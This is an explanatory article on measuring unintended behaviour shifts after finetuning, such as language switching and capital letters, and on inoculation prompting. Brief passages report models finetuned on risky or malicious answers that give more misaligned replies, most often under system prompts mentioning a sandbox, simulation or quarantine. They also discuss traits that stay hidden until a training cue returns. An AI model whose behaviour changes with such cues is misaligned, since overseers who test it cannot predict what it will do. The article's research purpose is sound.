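# Measuring unintended behaviour shifts after finetuning, such as language switching

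## Finetuning, unintended traits and how they are counted

Finetuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to fit a general model to one job, such as solving mathematics problems or drafting legal text. The dataset usually consists of prompts paired with the replies the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make those replies more probable after those prompts. The finetuned model often also changes in ways the developer didn't intend. For example, it may start answering English questions in Spanish or writing in capital letters.

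A language model produces text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and finetuning raises the probability of every token in the example reply. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, written in Spanish. One of them reads "Natalia vendió 72 clips". Training raises the probability of "vendió" as well as "72", because nothing in the data marks the language as incidental. The examples also fit the rules "answer mathematics problems in Spanish" and "answer everything in Spanish" equally well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built such a dataset, with the answers also in capitals, and found that the finetuned model used both Spanish and capitals in general chat. They suggest that models generalise broadly by default, possibly because a broad rule is the more stable solution, though this explanation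 is conjecture.

The same thing happens by accident in real training data. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes writes program code when a prompt merely uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because of about 250 training examples that correct false premises, such as the premise that James Watt invented the airplane. The evidence for the first link is correlational, but Murray and colleagues tested the second by retraining models with fewer of those examples, or with added examples that accept true premises, and the false denials became rarer.

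Developers cannot yet reliably predict the side effects of finetuning by reading the dataset, so they have to measure them. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards one of 24 behavioural traits at a time and measured how the others changed. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from the company Anthropic, had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured side effects of finetuning (1 would be a perfect ordering). Running the same finetuning on other models and using their side effects as the prediction did better, at 0.71.

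### The shift is a difference between two rates

A *trait* is a feature of a model's replies that one can score, such as being in Spanish or flattering the user. A *surface trait* belongs to the form of the text (language, letter case, favourite words) and not to what the text says. The *trait rate* is the share of replies that show the trait. The *shift* is the change in that rate between the model before finetuning and the model after it:

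$$\text{shift}(P, s) = r_{\text{after}}(P, s) - r_{\text{before}}(P, s)$$

Here $P$ is a stated set of prompts, $s$ is a stated system prompt, and $r$ is the trait rate on $P$ under $s$. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation that sets how the model should behave, such as "You are a helpful assistant."

If a model answers 2 of 100 English prompts in Spanish before finetuning and 31 of the same 100 afterwards, the rate rises from 0.02 to 0.31, a shift of 29 percentage points. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool, the sampling error is about 10 points either way, so the shift over the whole pool plausibly lies between 19 and 39 points. That range is far from zero, so the finetuned model does answer this kind of prompt in Spanish more often than the original model.

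The developer can't tell from the count what the model would do on other prompts or under another system prompt, or whether a second finetuning run would give the same result. The count also doesn't prove that the Spanish in the data caused the behaviour. Hunter and colleagues found that models drift in characteristic ways whatever trait the training targets, so the clean comparison is with a second copy of the model, finetuned on the same mathematics in English.

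Published shifts are reported in different units, which matters when comparing them. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) reports relative deviations from the original model, while Hunter and colleagues convert scores to log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, before subtracting them. A move from 2% to 31% and a move from 40% to 69% are both shifts of 29 percentage points. In relative terms, the first is a rise of 1,450% and the second a rise of about 73%. In log-odds, the first is 3.1 and the second 1.2. All three measures are valid, but when a trait starts near zero, as Spanish replies to English prompts do, the relative figure depends more on the tiny starting rate than on the finished model's behaviour, so percentage points are the safer default.

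A trait score also depends on which replies are in the denominator. Finetuning can break a model so that some of its replies are gibberish, and researchers usually discard those before scoring. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) report one control condition for harmful financial advice in which their filter rejected 287 of 600 replies. They warn that the low trait score in that condition describes only the replies that passed the filter.

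### Different prompts, different quantity

The $P$ and $s$ in the formula matter. *Held-out prompts* are test prompts that the developer did not use in training. Without them, a high trait rate might mean only that the model has memorised its examples. *Out-of-distribution prompts* are held-out prompts of a different kind from the training prompts, such as general chat after training on mathematics. In that case, Spanish replies to new mathematics problems show that the model learned the trait, while Spanish replies to a request for a dinner recipe show that the trait has spread. People usually mean this spread when they refer to an unintended shift.

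The same models can give different results on the two kinds of prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) finetuned models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They varied the system prompt used in training. On held-out GSM8K problems, both traits were almost at their maximum, and training with an irrelevant sentence as the system prompt made no visible difference. On UltraChat, a collection of general chat, the irrelevant sentence made the traits spread further, an effect that testing only on mathematics would have missed.

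The system prompt matters as much. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives an unusually clean example, though it measures misaligned answers rather than a surface trait. Before finetuning on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 2% of out-of-distribution prompts under each of four system prompts. Afterwards, the rate was 17% under the ordinary system prompt, 27% when the system prompt mentioned a sandbox, 33% when it mentioned a simulation and 37% when it mentioned quarantine. The shift is therefore 15, 25, 31 or 35 points depending on the system prompt, and no further fact makes one of these the model's true shift. On prompts like those in training, the shift under the ordinary system prompt is 21 points.

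This model had a *conditional trait*, which is a trait the model expresses much more strongly when the prompt contains a cue from training. The mentions of quarantine and the rest resembled the system prompts used in the finetuning. Conditional traits are a particular hazard for studies of *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts request an unwanted trait so that the model shows it less when the request is absent. Dymkiewicz and colleagues finetuned a model on French answers, most of them in capitals, with such a request attached. Under a standard helpful-assistant prompt, 11.5% of the letters in its replies were capitals on average, against 4.9% before finetuning. The average across six other kinds of prompt setting, none of which asked for capitals, was 31.1%. Someone who tested only the standard prompt would therefore wrongly conclude that inoculation had nearly solved the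 problem.

### Sampling and seeds

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different replies. The *temperature* $T$ adjusts the probabilities used in the draw. The program divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by $T$ and picks token $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At temperature 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and at temperature 0, by convention, it always picks the most probable token.

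Sampling temperature can change a trait rate completely. If the 31 Spanish replies in the example arose because the model opens in Spanish with probability 0.31 on every prompt, the count would fall to zero at temperature 0, because the model would always choose the English opening. If instead 31 of the prompts draw Spanish almost with certainty and the other 69 never do, the count would stay at 31. Sampling several replies per prompt can distinguish these cases, but a single reply per prompt cannot. Tan et al. and Dymkiewicz et al. both sample at temperature 1, which is the right choice for estimating how often users would see the trait if the deployed system also runs at that temperature.

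Training has its own randomness, including the order in which the model sees its examples. A number called the *seed* fixes this randomness, and training with several seeds gives several comparable models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, finetuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on their Greek test was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or method they had been trying to interpret. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs.

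Surface traits may still vary with the seed. The Greek share was at its ceiling, where it had no room to vary, and a trait that a model has half learned may well be less steady. Equal rates can also hide disagreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) separates the spread of an overall score across seeds from the consistency of individual predictions. Similarly, two models can each give 31 Spanish replies out of 100 but give them to different prompts. Three seeds per condition is common, as in the experiments of Tan and colleagues and of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once.

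### Three ways to score a reply

A *rule-based check* is a program that applies a fixed rule to judge whether, or how strongly, each reply shows the trait. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, count a reply as capitalised if it has at least five alphabetic tokens and at least 80% of them are uppercase. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead average the share of letters that are capitals, with no threshold. Both rules are exact and repeatable, but they measure different things. If every reply were half in capitals, the first rule would give a rate of zero and the second a score of 50.

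Rules also work for languages with their own alphabet. Kirouane and Petrocheilos remove code and mathematical notation, then compute what share of the remaining Greek and Latin letters are Greek. Spanish and English share an alphabet, so telling them apart takes a *language identification program*, a classifier such as fastText that has learned from labelled text which words and letter sequences go with which language. It outputs the most probable language, but is less reliable on very short replies and replies that mix languages.

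An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's replies for a trait. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each reply from 0 to 100 for how far it was in Spanish, and counted the trait as present above 50. They used the same method for capitals. An LLM judge can score almost any trait one can describe, including traits like flattery for which nobody can write a rule, but it makes errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of replies with the trait that it labels correctly, and its *specificity* is the same share for replies without the trait. When either is below 100%, the measured shift can differ from the true one.

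### Wanted shifts, lost abilities and obedience

Whether the 29-point shift is unintended depends on what the developer wanted. A developer building a Spanish tutor, for example, would want a larger shift. A study therefore has to state the developer's intention separately from the measured shift.

A model's default behaviour can change without any loss of ability, so the 29 points also don't show that the model has forgotten any English. Thede and colleagues build their whole test suite around this distinction, separating what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does unprompted, and how reliably it follows instructions. In the running example, a quick check is to give the model the 31 prompts again with the instruction "Answer in English." If it answers in good English, its default changed but it kept the ability. If it answers in Spanish, the cause is still unclear, because the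 model may have lost its English or may have stopped following that instruction.

The second possibility occurred in the Greek models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos. After finetuning, the models could still reason in English but no longer reliably did so when told to. They reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, including in English for English questions, but followed an explicit instruction to think in English less than half the time.

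Finetuning can cause real losses alongside the wanted shifts, and the obvious explanation for those losses can be wrong. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes finetuning that got models to reply in the requested language but lowered their correctness in English from 86.2% to 74.1%. The foreign-language data explains almost none of this loss, because finetuning on English alone lowered correctness to 74.5%.

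Following instructions can also be mistaken for a behaviour shift. A model that writes Spanish because the system prompt says "You always speak in Spanish" has not shifted. The model before finetuning would also have complied, so both rates are near 1 and the difference is near 0. The mistake comes from testing only the finetuned model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues avoid counting compliance as a shift by excluding direct requests from their measure of unwanted capitals. One of their models scored 5.2 across prompt settings that did not ask for capitals and 90.6 under the instruction that did, so an average over the two would not represent its behaviour in either case.

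Some prompts are ambiguous. Kwon and colleagues tried 20 system prompts on their models finetuned to write in capitals, including "Write like an emergency alert system." Plenty of models might answer that in capitals with no special training. If a finetuned model does so, the reply could reflect a leftover from training or a sensible reading of the request. Giving the same prompt to the model as it was before finetuning is the way to find out.

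## Experiments that plant Spanish and capital letters in the training data

Researchers can write a known trait into the training answers, finetune a model on them and measure how far the trait spreads. This spares them from working backwards from a behaviour to its cause in the data, as they must when a shift turns up after ordinary finetuning. Spanish and all-capitals text suit this method because a model rarely produces either in reply to an ordinary English prompt, both are easy to spot, and a text can have one without the other.

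Experimenters who plant a trait control the data, so they can answer questions that an ordinary finetuning run leaves open. They can test whether the trait caused a shift by training a second model on the same answers without it. Varying the share of answers that carry the trait shows how the size of the shift depends on that share. If the answers carry two traits, such as Spanish and capital letters, and the experimenters act against only one, any change in the other shows how selective the intervention was. Planting also tests the measurement, because if a scorer finds little Spanish in the output of a model trained only on Spanish answers, either the scoring or the training has gone wrong.

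These experiments can't show how often such shifts arise in ordinary finetuning, because putting Spanish in every training answer creates the conditions under which it is most likely to spread. Measuring how often accidental shifts happen requires studying real datasets and released models.

### Mathematics answers in capital Spanish

Tan and colleagues took the questions and worked solutions from GSM8K's training set. They had GPT-4o rewrite each solution in Spanish and in capitals, and left the questions in English. A language model then rated each rewritten solution for correctness from 0 to 100, and they discarded those below 90. Without this filter, the finetuned model could have learned wrong arithmetic along with Spanish and capitals.

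They finetuned GPT-4.1 on these examples through OpenAI's finetuning service, using its recommended settings, which typically meant one to three passes through the data. To test the model, they drew 100 random prompts from UltraChat, sampled replies at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o judge both traits, with a cut-off of 50.

Both traits spread to general chat, as described earlier, and a hundred prompts are enough to detect a shift that large. They are less reliable for showing that a trait is absent, because a model that shows no Spanish in 100 replies could still have a true rate of about 3%. The same uncertainty applies to the "near zero" results below.

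### Removing one trait and keeping the other

A developer who wants the capitals but not the Spanish could rewrite the answers in English, but that would require new data. Inoculation prompting changes only the system prompt. Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to the system prompt of every training example, left the questions and answers unchanged, finetuned as before, and removed the sentence for the test.

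The resulting model almost never used Spanish on the UltraChat prompts but still often wrote in capitals. When the inoculation prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", the model rarely wrote in capitals but often used Spanish. Neither model's training data contained any answers in capitalised English or in Spanish with normal capitalisation, so both models produced combinations they had not been trained on.

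Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, and Tan and colleagues could not say why. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports an effect that may explain this. A fixed training prompt can tie the other trait to that prompt as well, so both traits weaken when the prompt is removed. This can't fully explain the GPT-4.1 result, because the capitals prompt was also fixed and the model inoculated with it still learned to respond in Spanish.

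The same spillover appears elsewhere, and it can be large. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on malicious answers written entirely in capitals, and inoculated only against the malice. Without inoculation, 99.4% of the finetuned model's output was uppercase. With inoculation prompts drawn at random from a set of three, the figure was 54.8%, while the malice score fell from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100. A single fixed prompt removed nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. This may be partly because Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which they found makes inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly. OpenAI's service trains on the answers alone.

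Tan and colleagues used "suppress" to describe inoculation's effect on traits in the 2025 version of their title, but changed it to the more cautious "reduce trait expression" in the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The new wording is more accurate because prompts can still bring the inoculated trait back.

### The replication on Qwen2.5-7B

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over 2,000 examples, with answers written by GPT-5-mini. They trained one model with the prompt "You always respond in Spanish", another with "You always speak in all-caps", and a third with the ordinary "You are a helpful assistant". Then they counted the replies that showed exactly one of the two traits, under two test prompts.

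| Model | English capitals, helpful-assistant prompt | Spanish without capitals, helpful-assistant prompt | English capitals, same prompt plus "Be concise" | Spanish without capitals, same prompt plus "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Finetuned, no inoculation | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Inoculated against Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Inoculated against capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

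The figures for the model without inoculation are tiny because it learned both traits, and a reply that is both in Spanish and in capitals is counted in neither column.

The two inoculated models act as controls for each other. Each was trained on Spanish in capital letters under a fixed system prompt, then tested without it. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, one model wrote normally capitalised Spanish in every reply, while the other did so in 4% of replies. Because both models lost their training prompt, its removal alone can't explain this difference, and the content of the inoculation sentence determined which trait survived.

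Tan and colleagues report that inoculating against Spanish did not impair the learning of capitals in Qwen, although it did in GPT-4.1. They base this on the test with "Be concise", where 75% of replies were in English capitals. Under the plain helpful-assistant prompt, 35% were in English capitals and 4% in ordinary Spanish. The remaining 61% were in Spanish capitals or ordinary English. Many replies of the first kind would mean that the inoculation often failed, and many of the second would mean that the capitals often failed to spread. The published rates don't separate the two, so it is unclear whether Qwen learned the capitals well under this prompt.

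### Half Spanish, half French

In the capital Spanish experiment, every training answer is in both Spanish and capital letters. Tan and colleagues also tested two traits that never appear in the same example, by rewriting half of the GSM8K answers in Spanish and the other half in French. After finetuning on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 answered the UltraChat prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%.

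Those figures mean that almost none of the replies were in English. Scoring only Spanish would show a shift of about 60 points, and scoring only French a shift of about 40, even though the share of replies in the user's own language had fallen by nearly 100. It is therefore safer to count all replies in the wrong language, then break them down by language. The lean towards Spanish deserves less attention, because a model with no preference between the two languages would produce a split at least that uneven in about 6% of runs of 100 prompts.

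The researchers then attached the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half and left the French half without one. The finetuned model reliably answered in French. When they inoculated the French half instead, the model reliably answered in Spanish.

This is weaker evidence for inoculation than the capital Spanish result. The system prompt was present in every Spanish example and absent from every French one, so a model could learn "Spanish when there is a system prompt, French when there is none" even if the prompt's content was unrelated to Spanish. The test had no system prompt, so that rule, like inoculation, predicts French.

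Another experiment on Qwen bears on whether the meaning of the sentence matters. Tan and colleagues first taught the model to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then finetuned it on German answers only, under one of three system prompts, and tested it as Bob. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the model answered in German even as Bob. After training under "You always speak German" or "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model trained under "You are Alice" answered in German as Bob, so the same prompt prevented the shift only when the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice.

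### Why an expected trait spreads less

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves training less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The mathematics of a training step makes this plausible. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, and the training answer contains token $y$, then the loss $L = -\log p_y$ changes with the raw score $z_i$ of each token as follows:

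$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

Training moves the scores against this gradient, raising the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowering every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The incorrect tokens with the highest probability therefore have their scores lowered the most.

For simplicity, this example treats whole words as tokens. The training answer contains "VENDIÓ", which is Spanish for "sold", in capitals. With no system prompt, the model predicts "sold", so the training step lowers the probability of "sold" and raises that of "VENDIÓ". Those words differ in both language and case. With the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model predicts "vendió", so the step lowers the probability of "vendió" instead. Because "vendió" and "VENDIÓ" differ only in case, the step pushes the model strongly towards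 capitals and only a little towards Spanish.

Grant and colleagues found evidence for and against this explanation. Inoculation prompts did lower the model's prediction error on answers with the trait, as the explanation requires. Irrelevant prompts gave almost no protection. Models trained under neutral instructions acquired 95% as much malice as an unprotected model, and models trained under random sentences acquired 97% as much. But models trained under prompts that asked for flattery acquired only 66% as much on average, with the protection from single prompts ranging from almost none to nearly complete. A request for flattery doesn't obviously make malice less surprising, so the explanation is probably right in outline but incomplete.

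### Log probabilities of fixed replies

Sampling replies can miss a trait that is just starting to emerge. If a model would answer in Spanish once in a thousand replies, a test with 100 replies will usually find none. For Qwen, Tan and colleagues therefore also wrote replies themselves and computed the model's probability of producing them.

They chose ten questions with one-word answers, such as "What is the common word for H2O?", and used the system prompt "Respond with a single word". For each question they fixed one reply in English capitals ("WATER") and one in normally capitalised Spanish ("Agua"), so that each showed only one of the planted traits. The log probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

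$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A log probability of 0 means the model is certain to give a particular reply, and more negative values mean the reply is less likely. Suppose finetuning raises the log probability of "Agua" from −12 to −7, which increases its probability about 150-fold, from 0.0006% to 0.09%. A sample of 100 replies would still contain no "Agua" about nine times in ten, and the measured trait rate would usually be zero both before and after finetuning. The log probability reflects the whole change. It also has no sampling error for a given model and question, so it can be used to compare checkpoints saved during a single training run.

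In the run inoculated against Spanish, the log probabilities of the English words in capitals quickly rose to almost 0, while those of the ordinary Spanish words soon levelled off. The curve for the English capitals is more informative, because a low value for "Agua" could mean that the model prefers "Water", "WATER" or "AGUA". The probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1, so when "WATER" is nearly certain, almost no probability remains for Spanish in any letter case. Under this prompt, the model had learned the capitals without the Spanish.

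The measure can also distinguish a weak inoculation from a strong one. In a variant of the Alice and Bob experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen to write in capitals as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then finetuned it on Spanish in capitals under one of the two names. "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish outright. "You are Alice" should have protected against capitals and left the model writing ordinary Spanish, but the average log probability of ordinary Spanish replies levelled off at around −5, or a probability of about 0.7%. A test on 100 sampled replies could easily have recorded that as zero.

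Log probabilities are more sensitive than sampled replies but cover less behaviour. Ten one-word answers under an unusual system prompt are weak evidence of how often a user would see the trait in a long reply. The measure also depends on the exact string, so the score for a Spanish answer can fall when a model switches to "El agua", even though it is still using Spanish. One of the ten questions asks for the opposite of "yes", which is "no" in both languages, so the reply meant to show Spanish without capitals is also the ordinary English answer. Log probabilities are good for detecting that a tendency has changed, but sampled replies are still needed to measure how often it appears.

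### French answers with and without capitals

Dymkiewicz and colleagues built a fuller version of the design, with two forms of every answer. They took requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and replies, and had GPT-5.4-mini translate the replies into French, written in capitals. The same model then restored normal capitalisation, keeping the wording as close as possible. This gave 5,000 pairs, each with a mixed answer that had both the wanted trait (French) and the unwanted one (capitals), and a clean answer that had only the wanted trait. Because the two answers in a pair differ in almost nothing but case, a difference between a model trained on the mixed answers and one trained on the clean answers is very probably due to the capitals.

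Qwen2.5-7B was finetuned on various combinations of planted traits, with "You write every response in ALL CAPS" as the inoculation prompt. The test used 200 real user requests from the WildChat collection, under the standard helpful-assistant prompt. An LLM judge scored the French in the responses from 0 to 100, and a program computed the share of capital letters.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues ran five other pairs of traits as well, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. To average over pairs with different scales, they normalised the scores. For a model with mean score $x$, the normalised score is

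$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - b}{a - b}$$

where $b$ is the score before finetuning and $a$ is the score of a reference model. For the wanted trait, the reference is a model trained only on clean answers, and for the unwanted trait it is one trained only on mixed answers. They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' shorter account, the normalised score is the distance the model has moved from its original state towards the fully finetuned reference.

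The French and capitals columns below give the published scores, and the last two apply the formula to them.

| Training data and method | French | Capitals | French, normalised | Capitals, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 1.2 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| All mixed | 27.5 | 90.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| All mixed, inoculated | 53.3 | 9.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 5% clean, 95% mixed | 32.0 | 83.0 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
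| 5% clean, 95% mixed, inoculated | 52.9 | 11.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 5% clean, 95% mixed, stratified inoculation | 71.2 | 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| All clean | 67.1 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| The 5% clean answers alone | 63.8 | 3.4 | 0.95 | 0 |

Inoculation cut the capitals score from 90.5 to 9.1 when all the answers were mixed. The score was 4.9 before any finetuning because normal text already contains some capitals.

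The normalised columns make different pairs of traits comparable, but the original scores are more informative for a single trait. A normalised French score of 1 means that a model scored at least as high as the reference model, which scored only 67.1, so it doesn't mean that the model always answers in French. Cutting the scores off at 1 also makes the stratified model look equal to the reference, although its French score was four points higher.

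The model trained only on mixed answers had an oddly low French score of 27.5, far below the model trained on the same French without capitals, even though every answer it saw was in French. It may have learned to write in capitals but often done so in English. It may have written poor French, which the judge is instructed to penalise. Or the judge may have underrated French in capitals. Converting the replies to lower case and running a language identification program on them would help to separate these explanations. Experimenters who plant a trait in the data still have to measure what the model learned from it. If the judge underrates French in capitals, some of the apparent benefit of inoculation, a rise from 27.5 to 53.3, comes from the scoring.

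### Showing the model where the capitals do not belong

The inoculated model used far more capitals across six other kinds of prompt setting (31.1 on average) than under the standard prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to the training data. When every training example carries the same inoculation prompt, the model gets no examples of how to respond without it.

The proposed remedy, *stratified inoculation prompting*, uses 250 clean answers, 5% of the data, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training. These answers have varied system prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant statements and instructions not to use capitals, while the mixed answers keep the inoculation prompt. The average capitals score across the six settings fell to 5.2, compared with 2.7 for a model trained only on clean answers.

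To see how much of this came from the prompts, they also compared three ways of labelling the same examples, without any repetition. With the inoculation prompt on every example, the French score was 52.9 and the average capitals score across the six settings was 31.4. Giving the clean answers the standard helpful-assistant prompt instead raised French to 64.8 but barely changed capitals, at 28.9. Giving them varied prompts left French about the same, at 65.9, and cut capitals to 9.8. A single ordinary prompt was therefore enough to recover much of the French, but varied prompts were needed to substantially reduce capitals in unfamiliar settings.

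The clean answers also had to be in French. In another test, 90% of the examples were mixed answers under the inoculation prompt, and the other 10% had neither French nor capitals. The model's French score under the standard prompt was then 2.1, the same as before finetuning. With French in that 10%, the score was between 61 and 69, depending on where the answers came from. Counting how often a trait occurs in a dataset is therefore a poor way to predict the shift, because a trait present in 90% of the training data can be missing from a model's default behaviour if the other 10% shows a different default.

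For this pair of traits, the simpler method of training on only the 250 clean answers works nearly as well as stratified inoculation. It gave a French score of 63.8 and an average capitals score of 2.7 across the six settings. Stratified inoculation scored about seven points higher on French but produced slightly more capitals. It has a larger advantage when a wanted trait takes more data to learn. For technical vocabulary in financial advice, training on the clean answers alone gave a score of 34.2, while stratified inoculation gave 80.1.

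These experiments assume that someone can tell clean answers from mixed ones, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced sorting errors on purpose. When they replaced half of the supposedly clean French answers with their capitalised versions, the average capitals score rose by 41 points. The opposite error, in which half of the answers under the inoculation prompt were actually clean, changed the score by about one point, within the margin of error. Across all six pairs of traits, corrupting 5% of the clean set affected only about 60 of roughly 5,000 training positions but still raised the average score for the unwanted trait by 7.3 points. The researchers chose the corrupted answers at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss the same subtle cases repeatedly. The effect of such errors has not been measured.

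## Experiments that change the system prompt between training and testing

Every test of inoculation changes the system prompt between training and testing. The training examples include a sentence such as "You always speak in Spanish", which the test prompts omit. If the finetuned model then answers in English, it may never have acquired a general habit of answering in Spanish, or it may have acquired the habit but tied it to that sentence. The trait rate is near zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

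Developers have good reason to care whether the habit depends on a cue, because they don't write every prompt the model will receive. If it does, any prompt that happens to resemble the cue could bring the habit back.

### Measuring a conditional trait

To count as conditional by Riché and Warncke's definition in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a trait must be substantially stronger with the cue than under a diverse set of prompts without it. The cue can be a whole system prompt, a repeated phrase or a piece of formatting. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to compute is

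$$\text{gap}(k) = r_{\text{after}}(P, s_k) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} r_{\text{after}}(P, s)$$

where $s_k$ is a system prompt containing the cue $k$, and $D$ is a set of varied system prompts that lack it. Many tests fall short on $D$, because they use only one helpful-assistant prompt.

The gap can be misleading when the cue asks for the trait, because the original model would also obey the request and show a similar gap. With an unrelated cue such as "Honey never spoils", the original model's gap would be about zero, so a 95-point gap in the finetuned model would have to come from training. It is therefore worth measuring the original model under the same prompts and including cues that don't ask for the trait.

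### Irrelevant, rephrased and neutral training prompts

A fixed inoculation prompt can reduce the trait it names, but it can also make the wanted traits depend on the prompt. Riché and Warncke changed the training prompts in three ways to tell these effects apart.

The first control replaces the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as the claim that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. Riché and Warncke checked that these sentences didn't elicit the traits before training. If an irrelevant sentence reduces a trait as much as the inoculation prompt does, the request in the inoculation prompt probably contributed little to the reduction.

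The second control replaces the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings. The request stays the same but no exact wording recurs, so the model can't tie the traits to one string. If the wanted trait then returns at test time, the fixed wording probably caused its absence. This control is imperfect because rephrasing may also weaken the inoculation itself, and the rephrasings still share a meaning that could act as a cue.

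The third control swaps one neutral prompt for another. For example, a model is trained under Qwen's default system prompt, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", and tested under "You are a helpful assistant." Neither prompt mentions a trait, so any drop relative to a model trained and tested under the same prompt comes from the change of prompt alone.

These controls fix an unfairness in the usual comparison. The uninoculated model is often trained and tested with the same system prompt, while the inoculated model's prompt always changes, so some of the difference between them may come from the prompt change rather than from inoculation.

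### Spanish and capitals compared with French and playfulness

Riché and Warncke repeated the experiment in which Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish. They inoculated against Spanish and capitals in turn, each time treating the other as the wanted trait. They tested on UltraChat questions under the helpful-assistant prompt.

Another version of the experiment had French as the wanted trait and playfulness as the unwanted one. It used about 10,000 general requests and put the inoculation prompt at the start of the user's message instead of in the system prompt. The training answers came from a model that was asked to reply playfully in French but used French only about three quarters of the time. The finetuned models' French scores therefore had a lower ceiling than the Spanish ones.

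| Change to the training prompts | Spanish and capitals | French and playfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence | Both traits spread further in general chat | Some traits fell partly or completely |
| One fixed inoculation prompt | Both traits fell | Both traits fell |
| Thousands of rephrased inoculation prompts | The wanted trait recovered, and the unwanted one rose too | Most of the wanted trait recovered, and the unwanted one rose slightly |
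| A different neutral prompt | Mostly no effect | Traits fell only when the test left out the neutral opening sentence |

In both experiments, the fixed inoculation prompt reduced the trait the developer wanted to keep. This doesn't always happen. When Tan and colleagues inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against writing in capitals, the model still wrote Spanish in every reply under the helpful-assistant prompt.

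With an irrelevant sentence as the prompt, Spanish and capitals spread further, though they should have spread less if any fixed prompt made traits conditional on itself. Riché and Warncke found this surprising and don't explain it. They suggest that an inoculation prompt works by letting the model quickly learn a conditional version of the trait, which reduces the need to learn a general one. That could explain why "You always speak in Spanish" also held back capitals when a fact about honey would not, because the Spanish prompt starts the model closer to the training answers. Their experiments don't directly test this conjecture.

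In the French and playfulness experiment, irrelevant sentences did reduce the traits, and the reduction grew with the size of the training set. Removing the neutral opening sentence from the test strengthened the reduction, and models trained with irrelevant sentences then showed neither trait. A researcher who ran only that test could wrongly conclude that a meaningless sentence is an excellent inoculation, when the model had learned the traits and the test had removed their cue.

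The two experiments differ in their data, in where the prompt was placed and in how consistently the answers showed the traits, so it is unclear why their results disagree. Using capitals as the unwanted trait probably doesn't explain why rephrasing had a drawback in the Spanish experiment. Riché and Warncke also paired French with capitals, using the general requests, and rephrasing then restored the French while the capitals stayed low.

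### How much of the inoculation effect survives

Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, mostly reduces the unwanted trait selectively, and they don't consider the earlier findings wrong. But they think the change of prompt accounts for part of the measured effect. They couldn't determine how large that part is, and it seems to vary a lot between experiments.

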